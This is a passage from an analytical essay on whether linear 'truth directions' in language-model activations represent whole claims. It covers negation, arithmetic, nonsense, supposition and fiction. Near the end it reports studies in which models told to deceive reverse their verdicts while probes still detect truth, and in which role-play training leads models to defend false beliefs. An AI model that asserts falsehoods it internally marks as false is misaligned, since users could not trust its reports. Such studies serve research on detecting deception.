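| Paris is not in Australia. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether the statement affirms or negates this. Bürger and colleagues don't describe it this way, but t_P behaves exactly as a direction for association should. The other direction, t_G, can't represent association, because it has to give the same reading for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia".

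These four statements also form a two-by-two table, with rows for whether the names fit and columns for whether the statement contains "not". Adding a signal for fit to a signal for "not" could not separate the true statements from the false ones. If one direction separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements, the network has combined the fit of the names with the negation.

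In LLaMA3-8B, at layer 12, the general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. Bürger and colleagues also learned the directions from five topics and tested them on a sixth. The general direction had AUROCs close to 1 for both kinds of statement, whereas the polarity-sensitive direction had AUROCs close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A classifier based on the general direction was 94 per cent accurate on new topics.

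The same formula accounts for the angles that Marks and Tegmark found. The direction from false to true is t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths g and p′, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is

(g² − p′²) / (g² + p′²)

The cosine is −1 when only the fit component is present, 0 (a right angle) when the two components are equally strong, and 1 when only the truth component is present.

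If fit is simpler to compute than truth, it should appear in earlier layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on other plain statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had AUROCs near 0, which means they reliably ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers onwards, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

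They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 0.38 and t_G for about 0.1. At layer 12 they were equal, at about 0.33 each, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the earlier study had measured the network partway through a computation.

Poulis and colleagues describe the early signal as mainly sentence polarity. That can't be quite right, because a probe that detected only "not" would be useless on plain statements, yet these probes were almost perfect on them. Both results make sense if the early layers encode that Paris goes with France, and the middle layers combine this with whether the statement affirms or denies the link.

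The results from Poulis and colleagues are some of the best evidence that a network represents more than a list of concepts, and they favour the view that networks combine concepts over several layers. The results also explain why researchers who looked at a single layer disagreed. However, Poulis and colleagues didn't examine the models' outputs, so their results don't show that the models use the later signal.

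Larger models may combine fit with negation more reliably. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on every topic for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues infer that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models, not the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success, and they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was near the one where Poulis and colleagues found fit and truth equally strong, so a later layer might have given a better result.

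### "And", "or" and arithmetic

Tests with "and" and "or" show less about whether a network combines the parts of a claim than tests with "not" do, although they look more demanding. Suppose a network gives each half of a compound statement a score of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The scores add up to 2 if both halves are true, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. An "and" statement is true when the total is 2, and an "or" statement is true when it is 1 or 2. A linear probe can therefore classify either kind by adding the two scores, but it can't classify statements with "not" this way.

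Probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single claims did better than chance on both "and" and "or" compounds in Llama-3.1-8B, though they did worse on "or" for three of the six topics. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data improved the separation of true compounds from false ones, while adding the compounds themselves helped only slightly. These findings suggest that the truth of each half is available to the probe, but they don't show that the network represents the two truth values separately.

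Simple equations are a better test than compounds. Poulis and colleagues used true equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" and false ones whose answers were too high or too low by 1 to 10. A probe could easily compute 37 + 15 minus the stated answer by adding a separate contribution from each number. But this difference is zero for true equations and can be positive or negative for false ones, so no single threshold separates them. A probe can separate them only with a signal that the two sides match. Few of these equations can have appeared in a model's training data as often as the location of Paris, so association is a less likely explanation.

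At layer 25, a probe trained only on such equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 across plain statements about cities, negated ones and pairs joined by "and". For the average to be that high, the AUROC on negated statements must have been well above 0.8. A signal of fit would have scored close to 0 on those, so the probe must have detected something closer to truth.

The direction works poorly when a claim takes several steps to check. For example, checking "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" requires counting the German cities and comparing the count with the stated number. A probe trained on such statements had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on similar statements about only two cities had 0.57. Probes trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The models may represent the truth of these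 statements in a way that a linear probe at the last token can't detect, or they may not have computed it by that point. Either way, a truth direction doesn't work for every claim that a model can process.

Rewording has mixed effects. In Bürger and colleagues' study, classifiers trained on English statements were only a few percentage points less accurate on German translations, which is evidence that they don't depend on particular words. But Patrick Haller and colleagues, cited by Poulis and colleagues, altered the wording of statements and found truth probes more fragile than earlier studies had suggested.

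When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the best truth direction also changed, becoming almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. Directions for differently worded instructions were much closer to each other. When the model is asked for a verdict, the probe may be detecting the answer, such as "yes", that the model is about to give. If so, some truth directions reflect an upcoming reply more than a stored property of the claim. None of these studies compares active sentences with their passive versions, the most relevant paraphrase for testing whether a truth reading depends on who did what.

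### How a match can become a direction

The experiments so far show that an activation can depend on how a claim's parts are paired, but not how the network does this. Ravfogel and colleagues built a model simple enough for them to work out the mechanism. Each training text is four tokens long, with two subjects each followed by an attribute. For example, the subject "the capital of France" may be followed by "Paris". In each text, either both attributes are correct or both are random. The model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. A normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length.

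The network processes each pair in four steps. It learns the first two during training, while the last two are part of its fixed design. For the false pair "the capital of France" and "Rome", they work as follows:

1. From the subject, it adds the attribute that usually follows, Paris, and subtracts the subject itself.
2. From the attribute, it adds the subject that usually precedes it, the capital of Italy, and subtracts the attribute itself.
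3. Attention puts these together. For the false pair, four terms remain: Paris − Rome + capital of Italy − capital of France. For the true pair, "the capital of France" and "Paris", every term cancels.
4. Normalisation then shrinks the vector for the false pair more, because the leftover terms make it longer.

A small calculation shows how this produces a truth direction. Suppose that all the learned strengths are 1, and that the residual stream at the attribute also contains the attribute's embedding and a fixed vector for its position, each of length 1 and all at right angles. For a true pair, the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. For a false pair, averaging over two tokens halves each of the four leftover terms, so the squared length is 2 + 4 × (½)² = 3. Normalisation shrinks the position component from 1 to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for the true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for the false one. A linear probe can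 separate the two with a threshold of 0.65, although the position vector contains no information about France or Paris.

Ravfogel and colleagues use the crossed argument to show that no linear probe can separate true from false pairs before normalisation, because the vector at that point is a sum of one contribution from the subject and one from the attribute. When they trained a fuller version of the network, with learned embeddings and attention, probes likewise did no better than chance before normalisation and worked after it.

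A network has a reason to learn this if false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues looked at news articles in which annotators had marked which events certainly did or didn't happen. About 2 per cent of the mentions were of events that certainly didn't happen, and two such mentions occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A network that notices one falsehood can therefore be less confident that the next statement will be correct. In the simple texts, the benefit of knowing whether a text is true is

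H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction, where ρ is the share of true texts and the number of possible attributes is very large. This is a full bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

Even that small benefit was enough for the fuller network to develop a truth direction. With 99 per cent true texts, it memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The direction also appeared with 99.9 per cent true texts, but not when all of them were true. Mácha had argued that a model trained only on truths might still be unable to represent them as truths, and the network trained only on true texts is a small example of that.

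This result is only weak evidence that the network represents unified propositions. The truth reading depends on how subject and attribute are paired, and the network uses it to make later predictions more or less confident. But the probe in effect reads only the length of a vector, which would be the same for any true pair, so the reading doesn't identify a particular claim. The network also learns "truth" only as the attribute that most often follows a subject, so it would count a widespread myth as true. The relation is already part of the subject, as in "the capital of France", so the network never has to combine three constituents.

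Large models probably do something more complicated. In Pythia-6.9B, Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation produces the truth direction, which developed gradually over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route. But it shows that a truth direction can work without a structured representation of the claim, so finding such a direction in a large model isn't enough to show that the model has such a representation.

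### Reversing subject and object

A symmetric association between Socrates and Plato would be equally strong for "Socrates taught Plato" and "Plato taught Socrates", though only the first is true. None of these studies reports a test that swaps the subject and object of factual claims about people or things. The statements about cities can't provide one, because none of the datasets includes reversed claims such as "France is in Paris".

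Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons come closest to showing that a truth reading depends on the whole claim. "Fifty is larger than thirty" becomes false when the numbers are swapped, and the model's activations separated true comparisons from false ones. But a probe could do this by subtracting the size of the second number from that of the first, which again needs only a separate contribution from each number according to its role. The directions that separated true from false for "larger than" and "smaller than" were roughly opposite, as one would expect if the main signal was a difference in size.

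Mixing "larger than" and "smaller than" statements makes the test harder. Fifty and thirty give four statements, two with each relation, of which two are true and two are false. If a score just adds separate contributions from each part of a statement, the true pair and the false pair have the same total, so the score can't classify all four correctly. An association between the numbers can't separate true from false either, because all four statements contain both numbers. A single direction that classified all four correctly would show that the network had combined the relation with the order of its terms. The transfer from comparisons to translations is indirect evidence that such a direction exists, because a difference in size has no obvious counterpart in a translation.

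Claims about people need a more careful design. If teachers in the data are usually older than their pupils, a probe can classify "Socrates taught Plato" by comparing ages. Researchers can avoid this by using relations that run in a circle, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors:

| True | False |
|---|---|
| Rock beats scissors. | Scissors beat rock. |
| Scissors beat paper. | Paper beats scissors. |
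| Paper beats rock. | Rock beats paper. |

In each column, every item wins once and loses once. If winners and losers contribute separately, both columns therefore have the same total, even if the network represents each item together with its role. The two columns also contain the same pairs, so symmetric association gives them the same total too. A linear probe that classified all six claims correctly would have to use something that depends on who beats whom.

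A probe could still succeed by detecting familiar phrases, such as "rock beats scissors". Researchers could reduce this problem by adding passive versions, such as "Scissors are beaten by rock", which reverse the order of the items. They could also invent the results. A text could report that the Reds beat the Blues, the Blues beat the Greens and the Greens beat the Reds, and they could then test the probe on statements about each match. The probe would measure truth according to the text rather than truth in the world, but it couldn't rely on anything the model had memorised about the teams. It would also have to work on teams and relations absent from its training data.

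If a truth direction failed such a test, that would be a problem for the view that it reads a whole claim, especially if the model could answer questions about who won, because the model would then have information about roles that the truth direction didn't reflect. Success would count against the view that networks hold only concepts and support the view that tying parts to roles matters, though it would also show that a sum of bound parts isn't enough.

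### Two claims, two verdicts

When a text contains both a true and a false claim, it is also unclear how the network keeps track of which is which. This matters for the truth signal that Ravfogel and colleagues describe, because the signal is useful only if it carries over from one claim to the next. In the simple network, the probe reads the signal at the subject of the second claim, where it concerns the first.

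Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar in a large model, Llama3-8B. They asked it to complete factual sentences that followed either two true sentences or two false ones. After the false ones, the model gave the right completion less than a quarter of the probability. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. But the sentences in each context were either all true or all false, and the researchers added the difference at every position. The difference could therefore represent how reliable the text is as a whole, rather than whether any one sentence is true.

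Compound statements don't settle this either, since a probe for "and" only needs to detect whether both halves are true. A sharper comparison would keep all the words the same:

- Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy.
- Paris is in Italy and Rome is in France.

A network that only registered which names in a sentence go together would register two matching pairs in each sentence. To classify the second sentence as false, it has to compare Paris with the country in the same clause. This would connect truth readings to the binding experiments, in which models tracked which country went with which person.

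None of these studies reports putting a true claim and a false one in the same context and testing whether the network represents which one is true. A simple test would use two independent claims in all four combinations of true and false, with each claim coming first in half the texts. At the end of the text, one probe would read the truth of the first claim and another the truth of the second. If the network had kept only a count of true claims, neither probe could distinguish texts where only the first claim is true from texts where only the second is.

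An intervention would then test whether the model uses the separate verdicts. The researcher would push the activation at the end of the first claim along the truth direction, from true towards false, leave the second claim alone, and ask the model about both. Marks and Tegmark changed only a small group of activations above certain tokens, which suggests this is feasible. If only the answer about the first claim changed, the verdict would be specific to that claim. If both answers changed, the direction would be better described as a measure of how far the model treats the text as reliable.

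## False, senseless and merely supposed claims

Most experiments on truth readings use meaningful sentences presented as plain statements, so they don't test two abilities that judgement requires. Someone who judges has to be able to tell a false claim from nonsense, such as Wittgenstein's "this table penholders the book", and to tell the claims she accepts from those she is only asking about or supposing.

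### Why a two-way probe misplaces nonsense

A two-way truth probe must classify even a senseless sentence, such as "The table penholders the book", as true or false. Researchers train such probes only on true and false statements, so the training doesn't determine how they should classify nonsense.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 0 for both and 5 for nonsense. A probe trained on true and false statements will use only the first number. If the penholder sentence has the activation (−0.2, 5), the probe will classify it as false, even though it is further from every true or false statement than the true statements are from the false ones. Because the probe can only classify sentences as true or false, this result isn't evidence that the network represents the sentence as false.

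Negation can help test whether a network distinguishes senseless claims from false ones, even with a probe that only classifies claims as true or false. Negating a false claim produces a true one, but "The table penholders the book" is senseless, and so is its negation. If a probe that handles negation correctly classifies both as false, the network isn't treating the unnegated sentence as an ordinary falsehood.

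### True, false and neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give probes a third category. They count a statement as true for a model if what the model learned in training supports it strongly enough, as false if the training supports its negation strongly enough, and as neither if it supports neither one. They reject three assumptions behind earlier probes:

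- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one direction, so whatever isn't true is false.
- The researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no basis for a verdict.
- The last token carries the verdict.

Their own method reads every token. It treats a statement as a bag of activations with one label for the whole bag, and trains a classifier for "true" in three steps:

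1. Train a linear classifier to find at least one token in each true statement that sets it apart from all other statements.
2. Label the highest-scoring tokens as positive, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Label all other tokens as negative.
3. Train a final linear classifier on these token labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do the same for "false" and "neither" and convert the three scores into probabilities. They then use conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The set has several labels when the probe is uncertain and is empty when the statement is too unusual for any category.

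Probing every token is relevant to unity because a fragment such as "The city of Riga is in" is not yet a claim. Two-way probes still confidently classified the text as true or false at words such as "the", "city" and "of". Those classifications can't be assessments of a claim, but they are unsurprising because the probes had not been trained on such words. The new method avoids this mistake partly because its second step labels those words as negative.

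The tests ran 16 models, each with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Statements in the "neither" category used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes, adapted to output "neither" when uncertain, often confidently classified these statements as true or false. Three-way probes did much better, and the one that read every token transferred best to new topics.

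Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood along a single axis, but the same result could occur if models did. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for truth and the second for familiarity, so that true statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, 0). The classifier that best separates true statements from the rest points along (1, 1), and the one for false statements points along (−1, 1). These directions are at right angles, even though true and false statements have opposite values for the first number.

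A more basic limitation is that the invented statements, unlike nonsense of the penholder kind, have constituents of the right kinds in the right places, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Frege held that a sentence with an empty name can express a thought that is neither true nor false, and a reader who has never heard of Staakess would sensibly withhold judgement. The third signal might detect only unfamiliar names. It is good evidence that models represent familiar and unfamiliar material differently, but it doesn't test whether they distinguish claims from non-claims.

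### Changing what counts as true

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used the same method to study how much a probe's boundary depends on the definition of truth. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then retrained it on the same activations, with one extra kind of statement relabelled as true. The extra statements were either invented ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), fictional ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or not statements at all but random numbers with the same statistics as real activations. The following percentages of the probe's verdicts changed:

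| Newly counted as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 5 | 12 | 41 |
| Fictional statements | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Random numbers | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Dies and colleagues describe the changes as beliefs that the model retracts or adds, although the model's activations never changed, so the results concern only where the invented statements lie. Invented statements are close to ordinary ones: in the city data, their average distance from true statements was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for false statements and 2.28 for fictional ones. A boundary that includes the invented statements therefore has to cut through the ordinary ones. For word definitions, about a third of all verdicts changed from true to not true.

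Dies and colleagues attribute the stability of fiction to its familiarity from training. The random numbers make this less convincing, because they are unfamiliar and moved the boundary about as little. Including anything that lies far enough away apparently does little to change how a probe classifies everything else.

The closeness of invented and ordinary statements suggests that a network can process "Dostab is a scencer" much as it processes a real definition, even though it has no basis for classifying the sentence as true or false. If so, a network can combine the parts of a claim without being able to assess it.

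### Nonsense made from familiar words

Researchers need nonsense made of ordinary words to separate senselessness from unfamiliarity. For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with interchangeable endings. "Chilling a drink using" could end with "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). People readily distinguished the inconceivable phrases from the impossible ones, but rated both as equally unlikely, close to zero. This counts against the idea that nonsense is simply what people consider least likely to happen.

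Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these categories in activations. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between activations at the full stop of matched sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". They used this average as a direction to decide which of two new sentences belonged to which category. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions worked at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. Inconceivable sentences could be separated from the others in earlier layers, and earlier in training, than improbable sentences could be separated from impossible ones.

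This is the best evidence here that networks meet the requirement of sense, since a sentence about baking a cake in a freezer is false, while one about baking it in a sigh is arguably not even false. The evidence isn't limited to word choice, because one test set paired sentences with the same words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

Even so, the direction could succeed by adding up separate contributions, one for a laptop that buys and one for a teacher that someone buys. As with truth, a crossed table would rule this out:

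| | … is asleep | … is an even number |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | Sense | Nonsense |
| Eight | Nonsense | Sense |

No sum of separate contributions can classify all four.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such category mistakes are senseless or just false. On the narrow reading that Felappi defends, a sneering teapot makes sense, and an even-numbered nurse might too. "The table penholders the book" is more clearly senseless because it has a noun where the verb should be. Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, found that sentence representations carry some information about syntax errors. They found signs of a signal that transferred between kinds of error only in the more recent transformers they tested, and they interpret this signal as a general sensitivity to oddity.

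A network can detect odd sentences without meeting the requirement of sense, because some odd sentences make sense. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) lists "the boy eat the sandwich" as an anomaly, but readers can still understand what it claims and check whether it is true. A network that meets the requirement should distinguish this ungrammatical claim from the penholder sentence, which makes no claim.

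### The same claim, asserted and supposed

A sentence can make perfect sense without anyone asserting it. Consider this argument:

1. If the doctor treated the nurse, the nurse was ill.
2. The doctor treated the nurse.
3. Therefore, the nurse was ill.

Someone who gives the argument asserts in the second line, but not in the first, that the doctor treated the nurse. If the words expressed a different proposition in each line, the argument would be invalid because of the ambiguity. The philosopher Peter Geach used arguments of this form in the 1960s to defend a point he found in Frege, that a proposition stays the same whether or not a speaker asserts it. Frege accordingly marked assertion in his logical notation with a separate stroke in front of the whole formula. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) describes the philosopher John Searle's related distinction between an utterance's propositional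 content and its force, such as that of a request or a command.

A probe that recovered the doctor as agent and the nurse as patient should therefore give the same output for "The doctor treated the nurse", "Did the doctor treat the nurse?" and "If the doctor treated the nurse". Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the model represents the claim as true.

What a reading of acceptance should do depends on how the model could know the claim:

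| | "Paris is in France" | "The doctor treated the nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | True | True, if the model relies on the text |
| Asked | True | No verdict |
| Supposed | True | No verdict outside the supposition |

A model can learn where Paris is during training, but it can learn about this doctor and nurse only from the text. Experiments with well-known facts can therefore test whether a truth reading stays the same when a claim's force changes. To test whether the reading responds to force, researchers need claims like the one about the doctor and nurse.

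### Questions and conditions

Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before well-known facts. Besides the change of direction already described, they found that probes trained on bare statements about cities became much less accurate at some layers when the question came first. Probes trained on arithmetic also became less accurate, but the drop was less severe. The results were similar when both kinds of prompt ended in a full stop, so a difference in the final token doesn't explain them.

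Probes also transferred better between topics when the model was given a question to answer. Those trained on one-step equations then had an average AUROC of 1.0 on factual statements, compared with 0.96 without an instruction. Perhaps the network assesses claims more uniformly when prompted for a verdict, much as a person may think of a claim without judging whether it is true until asked. But the probe may only be detecting the upcoming answer. The prompts also still contain a declarative sentence after the question, so they don't test a question such as "Is Paris in France?" on its own.

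The closest evidence on conditionals comes from *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), which measured how the reading for one sentence changes when others come before it. Supporting and contradicting premises moved the reading, and pushing a premise along the truth direction partly determined where a related conclusion fell along it. This resembles inference, in which accepting one claim commits a thinker to another. However, irrelevant sentences also moved the readings substantially, which no rule of inference would justify. The premises were also separate sentences in the context, not the first half of an "if" sentence.

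A test that uses "if" would need to separate the effect of supposing a claim from the effect of the word itself. "If the cook came in, there is soup" makes the soup depend on the cook, but "If you're hungry, there is soup" in effect asserts that there is soup. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to test models' answers in four languages. If a truth reading depends on whether a claim is asserted, it should differ for "there is soup" in the two sentences, even though both contain "if".

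It also matters at which token researchers read the activations. In "The doctor treated the nurse, or so the porter said", the activation at "nurse" is the same as in a plain assertion, because attention can't use later words. If the network represents the claim as only the porter's, it must do so at a later token. A theory like Hanks's, on which some contexts cancel a commitment, could describe such a network. Soames's theory, on which predication is neutral, could also describe it if the network represents no claim as accepted until the end of the sentence.

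### Fiction and pretence

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including truths in fiction such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. A probe trained on empirical facts could therefore distinguish what happens in a story from what doesn't, although neither happened in reality.

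This can be true even if fictional statements form a separate cluster, as Dies and colleagues found. If all the fictional activations are shifted by the same amount, their ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The network could represent both that a claim belongs to a story and that it is correct within the story, which is roughly what one would hope for given Frege and Geach's point.

Ying and colleagues put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before true and false statements. They labelled the false statements as honest, because the user had asked for them, and the true ones as lies. With these labels, a probe that detected literal truth regardless of the instruction would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected compliance would score near 1. The ordinary probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

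A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. Along its direction, true statements score higher than false ones in ordinary contexts and lower under the pretence. If the network merely added a signal for truth to a signal for pretence, the order would be the same in both contexts, so it seems to combine the two in some other way. However, the two contexts contained different statements, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

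Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to assess statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged plain factual statements correctly 97 per cent of the time under a neutral instruction and 10 per cent under the deceptive one. Probes could predict the model's answer from its activations in both cases. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the output.

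That may be so, but a separate probe was trained for each instruction. When a model reverses nearly all its answers, training can turn a probe for truth into a probe for the answer by reversing its weights. The activation was also taken just before the model replied. The results therefore don't show whether the probes detected a stored judgement or the answer the model was about to give. It would help to apply the probe from the honest condition, unchanged, to the deceptive one. Its output should stay the same if it detects truth and reverse if it detects the coming answer.

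### Speaking for someone else

Sincere assertion normally expresses belief, so it sounds absurd to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe it". *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tests how models handle this link by asking them about characters' statements. But a model can correctly identify what a character believes without accepting the claim, just as a person can quote a claim she rejects.

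Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for that difference in activations. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and tested it on false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After training on 300 answers in character, the model adopted the character's identity in 98 per cent of tests, but the readings for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05.

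This supports separating what a model says from what it treats as true. However, the probe's readings are hard to interpret. These outdated beliefs had an average reading of 0.43 after training, so nearly all of that must have been there before any role-play. The probe may partly measure how often people have asserted something, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that it could be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief. For all 15 characters, false claims that the character would have accepted also kept higher readings than false claims he would have rejected. The activations therefore contain some information about what the character would accept, even though the model doesn't treat those claims as it treats true ones.

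A deeper form of character training makes it harder to say what the model has judged. It raised the probe's readings by 0.12, which left them far below the level that would make these claims look true. But when challenged, the model now defended the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent after the simpler training, and it reasoned from them in 70 per cent of tests. The probe's readings suggest that the model still doesn't accept that the aether transmits light. If accepting a claim means relying on it in argument and inference, however, the model accepts the character's false beliefs to a considerable extent.
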